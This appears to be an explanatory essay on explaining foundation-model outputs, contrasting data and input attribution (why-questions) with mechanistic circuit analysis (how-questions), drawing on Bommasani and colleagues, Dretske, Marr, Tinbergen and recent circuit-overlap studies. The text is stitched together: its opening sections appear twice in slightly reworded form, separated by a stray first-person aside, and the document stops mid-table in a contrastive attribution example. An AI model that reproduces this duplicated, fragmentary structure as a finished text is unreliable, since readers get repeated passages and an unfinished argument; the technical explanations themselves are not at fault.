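# Why-questions and how-questions about foundation models: explaining outputs by training data and by mechanisms

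## What, why and how: three questions about a foundation model

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the most familiar kind. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. People can explain an output by finding the training data that caused the model to produce it, which answers a why-question, or by finding the parts of the network that computed it, which answers a how-question.

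In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a group of more than a hundred people at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for an unfinished model that serves as a common base on which others build task-specific systems. Their examples, BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, are now dated. A more recent one is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. It is convenient to use here because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training data and intermediate stages along with the finished models.

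### How training sets the parameters

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between simple processing units called neurons. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

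Training then consists of predicting text that already exists. The model computes probabilities for each token in a passage from the tokens before it, and the training program checks them against the token that really follows. Nobody has to label anything, so developers can use trillions of tokens. The *loss* is the number that records how poor the predictions were. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If a passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is about 2.3 (in natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. Over N tokens the program takes the average:

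$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and x_t for the token at position t.

The *gradient* is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone changed slightly. Where the number is positive, a higher parameter value would mean a higher loss, so the program lowers the parameter a little; where it is negative, the program raises it. This is gradient descent:

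$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Real training runs use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same, and the program repeats it on batch after batch of text. For the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), about 4 million tokens per batch and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. That works out to well over a million updates. A sentence about Canberra contributes a small part of one update, or of several if it occurs more than once. Much of the difficulty of why-questions comes from the fact that the finished parameters contain no record of which sentence changed them or how.

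A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment of training. Researchers can run an early checkpoint to see what the model could already do at that point. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), for instance, uses ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, ranging from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens into training.

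The network works in stages, or *layers*, each of which transforms the output of the one before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over a hundred independent experts, the first layers of an image model might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. These numbers are *activations*, values that the network computes for a particular input, whereas parameters stay the same for every input once training has ended.

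Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. When the network processes the word "is" in the sentence above, a head computes how much weight to give each token so far and brings in information from the heavily weighted ones, perhaps from "Australia". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block contains the neurons and processes each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which each head and block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect a block in layer 30 directly, which makes the network both powerful and laborious to trace.

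After pretraining, developers usually train the base model further on examples of good answers and with rewards for correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues used the same base model to make both Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct replies, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out intermediate reasoning first. A user can also adapt a model without changing its parameters, by putting instructions or examples in the prompt.

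### Three questions about one completion

Suppose that a user types "The capital of Australia is" and a model continues with "Canberra". What would it take to understand that?

The interpretability chapter of Bommasani and colleagues, by John Hewitt, Armin Thomas, Pratyusha Kalluri, Rodrigo Castellon and Christopher Manning, separates three levels of understanding, inspired by the neuroscientist David Marr. *What*-questions concern the kinds of behaviour a model can perform, and researchers answer them without looking inside the model. *Why*-questions concern the potential causes of that behaviour in the data. *How*-questions concern the internal representations and mechanisms that produce it.

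One correct completion about the capital of Australia answers very little of the what-question, which also covers whether the model can name the capitals of Kenya and Brazil, and whether it still produces "Canberra" when the user misspells "Australia", writes in French, or has just mentioned Sydney. Small changes in wording can affect performance a good deal. The 2021 chapter cites an experiment in which GPT-3 classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and its accuracy differed depending on whether the review led into a phrase about "her sentiment" or one about "my overall feeling". Since no general method can establish in advance which capabilities a model has, testers design prompts that require one particular competence. Psycholinguists, for example, pair a grammatical sentence with a copy that contains a single error, and check whether the model consistently prefers the correct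 one. All of these tests require only the ability to send inputs and receive outputs.

A why-question asks what caused a given completion. Some causes may lie in the prompt. If "capital" is changed to "largest city", a competent model should output "Sydney", so that word evidently affected the output. Scoring the parts of a prompt by their effect on the output is *input attribution*. Other causes are training documents without which "Canberra" would have been less probable. Scoring training examples by their effect is *data attribution*. The 2021 chapter allows for both kinds of cause. *Graph-based Neural Modules to Inspect Attention-based Architectures* (Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2022) adopts the scheme but defines "why" more narrowly, as finding what in the data set is responsible for the output. Although the answer to a why-question lies in the data, the methods often need full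 access to the model because they use its parameters and gradients. Data attribution also needs the training set.

A how-question about "Canberra" concerns the computation that produced it. An attention head may carry information about Australia to the last position in the sentence, where a later MLP block turns "Australia, capital" into "Canberra". The computation may also be less orderly than this. To find out, researchers have to record the activations and, for most purposes, alter them. Hewitt and his co-authors describe two broad approaches. Researchers may start from a hypothesis and test how much of some specific information each part of the network makes available. They may also start without a hypothesis and look for the inputs that activate a given part and the earlier parts that activate it.

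The ordering rests on a common view that knowing what a technology does is the simplest form of understanding it, while deep understanding means knowing which knowledge and mechanisms it contains and how they fit together. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs somebody tried, and an explanation by causes in the training data covers only the output it explains. A researcher who had identified the mechanism could predict outputs for inputs nobody had tried, and could also say which parts of a new prompt would matter. Hewitt and his co-authors expected knowledge of the mechanism to increase confidence in this way, and used addition as their example.

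The definitions do not imply that a person who reaches the top level has also reached those below it, although the word "levels" suggests this. A complete account of how the heads and blocks turn "Australia" into "Canberra" would not identify any training documents. The ordering ranks depth of understanding of the trained model, and the training set is not part of that model.

One could also ask the model why it gave that answer. Bommasani and colleagues considered training models to give an explanation with each response, but were sceptical because language models are exceptionally good at producing fluent, plausible text with no grounding in truth. The model's explanation is itself an output, so all three questions apply to it too.

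### One model or many

Once researchers have found the heads and blocks responsible for "Canberra", they still need to know how much the finding explains about the model's other outputs. The 2021 chapter treats this question as central and discusses it as the one model–many models nature of foundation models. At one end of a spectrum, the model uses a limited stock of general mechanisms for everything, such as mechanisms for giving meaning to words or comparing quantities. Researchers could then understand the whole model by studying those mechanisms. At the other end, the model is a large collection of independent experts, and every task needs its own investigation. The chapter describes it as unlikely, for example, that the parameters GPT-3 used for arithmetic had much to do with those it used to translate English into French.

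An explanation describes the mechanism that was at work on the inputs researchers examined. It therefore holds for another input only if the same mechanism is at work there, and a similar output does not guarantee that. The chapter warns against overgeneralising with an example from image recognition. If an explanation gives high importance to the horizontal line in one handwritten 7, that does not establish that the model recognises all sevens by their horizontal lines. Similarly, a model might use different mechanisms to complete "The capital of Australia is" and "Canberra is the capital of".

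This was a conjecture in 2021, and it was still one in 2022, when Carvalho and colleagues restated it as the possibility that regions of the weights correspond to sub-models. Researchers have since tried to test it, mostly by looking for *circuits*, sets of connected components that account for a model's behaviour on some task, and checking how much the circuits of different tasks overlap. As Li and Subramani recount, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that the circuits for two word-prediction tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. That looked like evidence for one model with shared mechanisms.

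Li and Subramani's own results make it look weaker. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and then disabled them. When circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. When circuits consisted of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The same networks therefore look like one model when divided into heads and blocks, but like many when divided into neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Such components may be necessary for every task without explaining how the model does any particular one, so a shared component is poor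 evidence of a shared method.

I would not lean too hard on any single overlap figure here, either.

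## What, why and how: three questions about a foundation model

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and people then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the most familiar kind. A foundation model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so there are two places to look for an explanation of an output. We can search the training data for what caused the model to produce the output, which answers a why-question, or search the network for the parts that computed it, which answers a how-question.

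Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They used it for an unfinished common base on which others build task-specific systems. Their examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, which are no longer current. A more recent example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. It is convenient because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training data and the intermediate stages along with the finished models.

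### How training sets the parameters

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Most parameters are weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units called neurons. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

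Training then consists of predicting text that already exists. The model computes probabilities for each token in a passage from the tokens before it, and the training program checks them against the token that really follows. Nobody has to label anything, so developers can use trillions of tokens. The *loss* is the number that records how poor the predictions were. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If a passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is about 2.3 (in natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. Over N tokens the program takes the average:

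$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and $x_t$ for the token at position t.

The *gradient* is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone changed slightly. Where the number is positive, a higher parameter value would mean a higher loss, so the program lowers the parameter a little; where it is negative, the program raises it. This is gradient descent:

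$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Real training runs use refinements of this rule, but they follow the same principle and repeat the step for each batch of text. For the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), about 4 million tokens per batch and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. That works out to well over a million updates. A sentence about Canberra contributes a small part of one update, or of several if it occurs more than once. Why-questions are hard to answer in large part because each contribution is so small and the finished parameters don't record which sentence changed them or how.

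A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment of training. Researchers can run an early checkpoint to see what the model could already do at that point. For example, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, ranging from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens.

The network works in stages, or *layers*, each transforming the output of the one before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over a hundred independent experts, the first layers of an image model might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Such numbers are called *activations*. The network computes them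 anew for each input, whereas its parameters stay fixed after training.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. When the network processes the word "is" in the sentence above, a head computes how much weight to give each token so far and brings in information from the heavily weighted ones, perhaps from "Australia". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block contains the neurons and processes each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which each head and each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. A head in layer 3 can therefore directly affect a block in layer 30, which makes the network laborious to trace.

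After pretraining, developers usually train the base model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same base model in this way to make both Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct replies, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out intermediate reasoning first. A user can also adapt a model without changing its parameters, by putting instructions or examples in the prompt.

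### Three questions about one completion

Suppose that a user types "The capital of Australia is" and a model continues with "Canberra". What would it take to understand that?

In the interpretability chapter of Bommasani and colleagues, John Hewitt, Armin Thomas, Pratyusha Kalluri, Rodrigo Castellon and Christopher Manning distinguish three levels of understanding, inspired by the work of the neuroscientist David Marr. *What* questions concern the kinds of behaviour a model can perform, and researchers answer them without looking inside it. *Why* questions concern the potential causes of its behaviour in the data. *How* questions concern the internal representations and mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

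A single correct completion about the capital of Australia does little to answer the what-question. Testers also need to check whether the model can name the capitals of Kenya and Brazil, and whether it still produces "Canberra" when the user misspells "Australia", writes in French, or has just mentioned Sydney. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. When researchers had GPT-3 classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, its accuracy depended on whether the review was followed by a phrase about "her sentiment" or one about "my overall feeling". Hewitt and his co-authors knew of no general method for determining in advance which capabilities a model has, so testers have to design prompts that require one particular competence. Psycholinguists, for example, pair a grammatical sentence with a copy that contains a single error, and check whether the model consistently favours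 the correct one. All of these tests require only the ability to send inputs and receive outputs.

A why-question is about the causes of a given completion. Some may lie in the prompt. Changing "capital" to "largest city" should make a competent model output "Sydney", so the word "capital" evidently affected the output. *Input attribution* scores the parts of a prompt by their effect on the output. Other causes are training documents without which "Canberra" would have been less probable. *Data attribution* scores training examples by their effect on the output. In the 2021 chapter, both kinds of cause count as answers to a why-question. *Graph-based Neural Modules to Inspect Attention-based Architectures* (Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2022) adopted the scheme but defined "why" more narrowly, as finding what in the data set is responsible for the output. Although the answer to a why-question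 lies in the data, many attribution methods need full access to the model because they use its parameters and gradients. Data attribution also needs the training set.

A how-question about "Canberra" concerns the computation that produced it. Perhaps an attention head carries information about Australia to the last position in the sentence, and an MLP block some layers later turns "Australia, capital" into "Canberra". The computation may also be less orderly. To find out, researchers have to record the activations and, for most purposes, alter them. They may start from a hypothesis and test how much of a specific piece of information each part of the network makes available. Or they may start without one and look for the inputs and earlier parts of the network that activate a given part.

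The ordering rests on a common view that knowing what a technology does is the simplest form of understanding it, while deep understanding means knowing which knowledge and mechanisms it contains and how they fit together. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody tried, and an explanation by causes in the training data covers only the output it explains. A researcher who had identified the mechanism could predict outputs that nobody had tested and tell which parts of a new prompt would matter. Hewitt and his co-authors expected knowledge of the mechanism to increase confidence in this way, and used addition as their example.

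Under these definitions, a person can reach the top level without having everything below it, although the word "levels" suggests otherwise. For example, a complete account of the heads and blocks that turn "Australia" into "Canberra" would not include any training documents. The levels are ordered by how deeply a person understands the model as it stands, and the training set is not part of that model.

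One could also ask the model why it gave that answer. Hewitt and his co-authors considered training models to produce an explanation with each response, but were sceptical because language models are exceptionally good at producing fluent, plausible text with no grounding in truth. The explanation is also an output of the model, so all three questions apply to it too.

### One model or many

Someone who has found the heads and blocks responsible for "Canberra" may still not know how far the finding applies to the rest of the model. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a central question and call it the one model–many models nature of foundation models. At one end of a spectrum, the model has a limited set of general mechanisms, such as ones for giving meaning to words or comparing quantities, and uses them for everything. Researchers could then understand the whole model by studying each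 mechanism. At the other end, the model amounts to a large collection of independent experts, and every task needs its own investigation. Bommasani and colleagues thought it unlikely, for example, that the parameters GPT-3 used for arithmetic had much to do with those it used to translate English into French.

An explanation describes the mechanism that was at work on the inputs researchers examined. It therefore holds for another input only if the same mechanism is at work there, which a similar-looking output does not guarantee. Hewitt and his co-authors give an example from image recognition. An explanation that attaches high importance to the horizontal line in one handwritten 7 does not establish that the model recognises all sevens by their horizontal lines. Similarly, a model might complete "The capital of Australia is" and "Canberra is the capital of" by different mechanisms.

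This was a conjecture in 2021, and it was still one a year later, when Carvalho and colleagues restated it as the possibility that regions of the weights correspond to sub-models. Researchers have since tried to test it, mostly by looking for *circuits*, sets of connected components that account for a model's behaviour on some task, and checking how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the circuits for two word-prediction tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, as Li and Subramani recount. That looked like evidence for one model with shared mechanisms.

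Li and Subramani's own results weaken it. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and then disabled them. When circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits did. When circuits consisted of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The same networks therefore look like one model when divided into heads and blocks, but like many when divided into neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Such components may be necessary for every task without explaining any particular one. The measured overlap also depends heavily on the method used to find circuits.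 Li and Subramani used two, and when circuits consisted of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested more directly whether an explanation carries over. They kept a circuit, replaced the activations everywhere else with those from a different prompt, and measured how much of the model's lean towards the correct answer survived. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a baseline with the circuit disabled as well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition. On a task where the prompt lists what is in each box and the model has to name the contents of one, it scored −0.17, worse than the baseline. The circuit for the boxes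 scored 0.12 on addition. This is compatible with the heavy overlap that Li and Subramani saw, because two tasks can need the same blocks but different connections between them.

A high score does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mix of the two tasks, and found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. It was largely the two separate circuits combined, with 55% of its connections found only in the boxes circuit and 15% only in the addition circuit.

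The same problem arises within a single task, which is the most awkward finding for anyone hoping to generalise. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt variants across three models, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the task the same. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Where only one did, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may merely overlap. But performance can drop sharply between variants, as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on prompts asking for that object and 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

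Mechanistic explanations may carry over better between versions of a model than between tasks. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that similar algorithms recur across checkpoints and model sizes even where the components that carry them out differ, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). To handle variety within a task, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

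## What a why-question asks for

Someone who asks why a model completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" may want any of several answers. One is that the prompt contained the words "capital" and "Australia". Another is that the training set contained encyclopaedia articles with this information. A third is that Canberra is the capital, and a fourth is that a chatbot that got capitals wrong would lose its users. All four could be true at once, but only the first two are about causes in the data.

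Bommasani and colleagues illustrate both kinds of cause with GPT-3, which could add two small numbers when its prompt included a few worked sums. They suggest that the causes in the prompt might be the two numbers and the causes in the training data might be examples of addition, but they qualify both suggestions with "though not necessarily". The caution is sensible, because the layout of a prompt can affect an output, and influential training text need not resemble the task.

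### Causes in the prompt

The simplest method of input attribution is deletion. A researcher runs the model on the full prompt, notes the log-probability of the output, removes one word, runs the model again and subtracts:

$$a_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here y is the output, x is the prompt and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word i. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Canberra" has a probability of 0.80 after the full prompt, 0.001 without "Australia", 0.02 without "capital" and 0.78 without "The". The three words then score 6.7, 3.7 and 0.03.

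Deleting a word can give a misleading score. "The capital of is" is not English, so part of the drop may come from the broken sentence rather than from the missing country. Replacing "Australia" with "Kenya" avoids this, but then the score depends on the replacement. If the prompt repeats the word, as in "Australia is a large country. The capital of Australia is", removing either "Australia" leaves the other, so both might score close to zero even though the completion depends on at least one of them.

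Gradients are cheaper, because one forward and one backward pass through the network yield scores for every word. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The program then computes gradients as it does in training, but with respect to the embeddings, and leaves the parameters alone. A common score multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

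$$g_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} \log p(y \mid x)$$

This is a linear estimate of how far the log-probability would fall if the embedding $e_i$ shrank to zero. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but suppose the embedding of "Australia" had just two, 3 and −1, with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2. The score would be 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0, far below the 6.7 from deletion. The two scores can differ because an embedding of zeros is not quite the same as a missing word, and because a slope measured at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change.

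The problem gets worse when the model is confident. The network first gives every candidate token a raw score, called a *logit*, then converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of an output's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.2 when p is 0.80 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Gradient scores therefore tend to shrink as the model becomes more certain, even though removing "Australia" would still ruin the completion.

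Much of this work began with image classifiers. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classification, calculating how much each unit in a layer contributed to the activity in the next. At the pixels, this produces a heatmap of the image. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, say that before foundation models, "explanation" in deep learning mostly meant input attribution of this kind. They also describe counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change in the input to get a particular output. They compare both to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response and ignored what lay between. The comparison fits the questions, which are about inputs and outputs, better than the methods, since computing a gradient requires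 the network's internals.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Even perfect scores for the prompt would not explain why "capital" and "Australia" lead this model to "Canberra", when a model with different training might answer "Sydney".

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguishes a *triggering cause*, which comes before an effect and is regularly followed by it, from a *structuring cause*, which makes the trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause.

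*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater, but it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of what somebody did when installing it. The structuring cause here is a past event, whereas in the mouse example it is the present condition of the computer. A language model has both kinds of structuring cause. Its present condition consists of its parameters, and the past events, which data attribution looks for, are the updates that training documents produced.

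Ludwig points out that a structuring cause is only a structuring cause relative to some effect and background conditions. The installer's movements triggered the wiring, and a sentence about Canberra likewise triggered a small change in the parameters when the training program reached it. The worked sums in GPT-3's prompt are part of the trigger if the background is the trained model, but they are structuring causes relative to the prompt's last line, because they affect how the model responds to that line. So the boundary between trigger and structure does not always fall between the prompt and the training set.

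Dretske was mainly interested in people. He wanted to show how beliefs can explain behaviour even if events in the brain trigger every movement. He thought beliefs do this as structuring causes, through what a person has learned. Ludwig objects that if somebody had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain his behaviour by his reasons, although he would have no history of learning.

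Similarly, if a file of random numbers happened to match the parameters of Olmo 3 exactly, the resulting network would complete every prompt just as Olmo 3 does. Input attribution would give the same scores, and the attention heads would perform the same functions, but no training document would have caused any of it. Ludwig's objection does little to undermine data attribution, because a person who asks which documents mattered is asking about the past.

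Another criticism carries over better. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), one of several replies, reports that many critics thought Dretske had explained only why a type of mental state causes one type of movement rather than another.

They wanted to know what role the state plays in each individual movement. The 2003 paper defends an extension of his account to cover this. Training explains why a model tends to output "Canberra" after prompts of a certain type, but a single completion also depends on the user's prompt and, if the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, on the random draw. Attribution methods avoid dependence on the draw by scoring a token's probability rather than whether it appears.

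### Marr's levels and Zednik's questions

The division into what, why and how draws partly on David Marr's work, but it does not match his three levels of analysis. A paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the level of representation and algorithm, it might use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry. At the level of implementation, it is made of mechanical parts or silicon circuits. None of the three levels covers how the register came to be that way.

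Marr also asked why-questions, but at the computational level and in a different sense. On Zednik's reading, a what-question asks for the function f that takes a system's inputs to its outputs. A why-question asks whether some regularity f′ holds in the environment between the things that the inputs and outputs stand for, and whether f tracks it. Zednik's example is a program that assesses loan applications. It may output 0.794 for a certain combination of income, date of birth and address, which answers the what-question. To answer the why-question, one has to interpret 0.794 as a high risk that a person with that income and address will not repay.

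| Question | Bommasani and colleagues | Zednik, following Marr |
|---|---|---|
| What | Behaviours the model can perform | Function from inputs to outputs (computational level) |
| Why | Causes in the prompt or training data | Regularity in the environment that the function tracks (computational level) |
| How | Internal representations and mechanisms | Steps between input and output (algorithmic level) |
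| Where | No separate question | Physical parts that carry out the steps (implementational level) |

Authors also disagree about the bottom row. Zednik has in mind hardware and even the country where a server stands. For He and colleagues, a set of neurons in a network is an example of implementation, so authors may differ on whether a circuit of attention heads belongs to "how" or "where".

The change in the meaning of "why" has larger consequences. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that was trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but learned to classify the weather, because the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one. For Zednik, the correlation between the weather and the type of tank answers the why-question. Data attribution would instead rank the photographs by their effect on the network's output.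 Somebody would still have to look through the top of the list to notice the clouds, and an engineer who knew about the clouds would still not know which photographs had the most effect.

Showing that an output fits an environment is also different from showing what caused it. Zednik explains why a network classifies an image as a 2 rather than a 7 by noting that the image depicts a 2. This is informative if someone suspects that the network might be responding to something else, but it does not identify anything in the training set. The wrong answer "Sydney" does not correspond to any fact about capitals, but it has causes in training just as a correct completion does. Zednik allows the environment to be the one in which the system learned, which brings his question closer to data attribution, but the answer is still a pattern in the data rather than a set of examples.

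The useful answer to a why-question depends on who asks it. A person refused a loan by a bank wants to know which facts about her affected the decision. A regulator may want to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the risk score. Zednik treats both as asking why-questions. Neither needs a list of earlier applicants from the training set, though an engineer who has to repair that set might.

Marr's levels can also describe training. Davies and Khakzar discuss earlier work by Hamrick and Mohamed, who took maximising a reward as the computational level, the learning algorithm as the algorithmic level, and choices such as the network's architecture as the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar object that this scheme doesn't describe what the trained network represents. But the scheme does include training documents, as inputs to the learning process. Data attribution is then roughly input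 attribution for the training program, with the finished model as the output.

### Development, causal history and parts

Biologists use a broader set of four questions, proposed in 1963 by Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour: what a behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it, and how it develops during an individual's life. Iyad Rahwan and others adapted them to machines in 2019. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* summarises the result: machines have mechanisms, develop by taking in information from an environment, and behave in ways whose consequences make particular machines more or less common. Past environments and human decisions also continue to influence them.

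The question "why are this chatbot's answers so short?" could reasonably be answered in four ways. A mechanistic answer identifies whatever in the network makes it stop early. A developmental answer describes its training, which may have included short answers. A functional answer says what the behaviour achieves: short replies may please users, which leads companies to deploy more models of the same kind. An evolutionary answer traces the earlier systems whose designs the developers copied.

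Development includes more than training data. He and colleagues also list architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they mention learning from examples in the prompt as development over a machine's "lifetime". Data attribution therefore covers only part of Tinbergen's developmental question. It scores documents while holding the architecture and settings fixed, although changing either might have altered the output more than any document did.

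The words "why" and "how" don't clearly distinguish these. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) classifies questions about function and evolution as why-questions, and questions about mechanism and development as how-questions. By that convention, an explanation from training data answers a *how*-question, whereas in Bommasani and colleagues' usage it answers a *why*-question. The biological convention reserves "why" for the reasons a species has a trait, and a single trained model is more like an individual animal than a species.

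The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of explanation without using the words "why" and "how". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he separated *etiological* explanation, which traces an event's causal history, from *constitutive* explanation, which describes the internal causal mechanisms that account for the event's nature. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the distinction to the human capacity for memory. An etiological explanation describes how a person came to have it, including the growth of the hippocampus and interactions with parents. A constitutive explanation breaks it down into the components whose organised activities make it up.

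The distinction between explaining something by its causal history and explaining it by its parts comes closest to the division between why-questions and how-questions about foundation models. Training documents and prompts belong to the causal history of an output, while attention heads and MLP blocks are the parts that give the model the capacity to produce it. The match is imperfect because running a network is also a sequence of events. A researcher who follows activations from "Australia" through the layers to "Canberra" is tracing the recent causal history of one output. The same components provide a constitutive explanation, one in terms of parts, when the question is how the model can name capitals at all.

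From here on, "why-question" means a question about how data caused a model's output. Unless the prompt is at issue, the question is which training examples led to one model's output for one fixed prompt.

### Why this output rather than another

A why-question is incomplete without an alternative. With a *contrastive* question, we ask why one thing happened rather than another, such as why the thermostat turned on the heater rather than the washing machine.

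Even an explanation that cites only the prompt depends on which alternative the output is contrasted with. If the question is why the model answered "Canberra" rather than "Sydney", the word "capital" should explain most of the difference, because both cities are in Australia. If the alternative is "Nairobi", the word "Australia" should matter more, because both cities are capitals.

It matters for training data too. Suppose that "Canberra" has a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and "a" 0.05 (as in "a planned city"), with no other candidates. Suppose also that three training documents changed the logits of these tokens by the amounts in the first three columns of numbers below. The figures are again invented. The contrast scores are differences between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on that difference:

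$$\log \frac{p(\text{Canberra})}{p(\text{Sydney})} = z_{\text{Canberra}} - z_{\text{Sydney}}$$

| Training document | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "a" | "Canberra" rather than "Sydney" | "Canberra" rather than "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entry on Canberra | +0.30 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Quiz on the capitals of other countries | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Travel guide to Sydney | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

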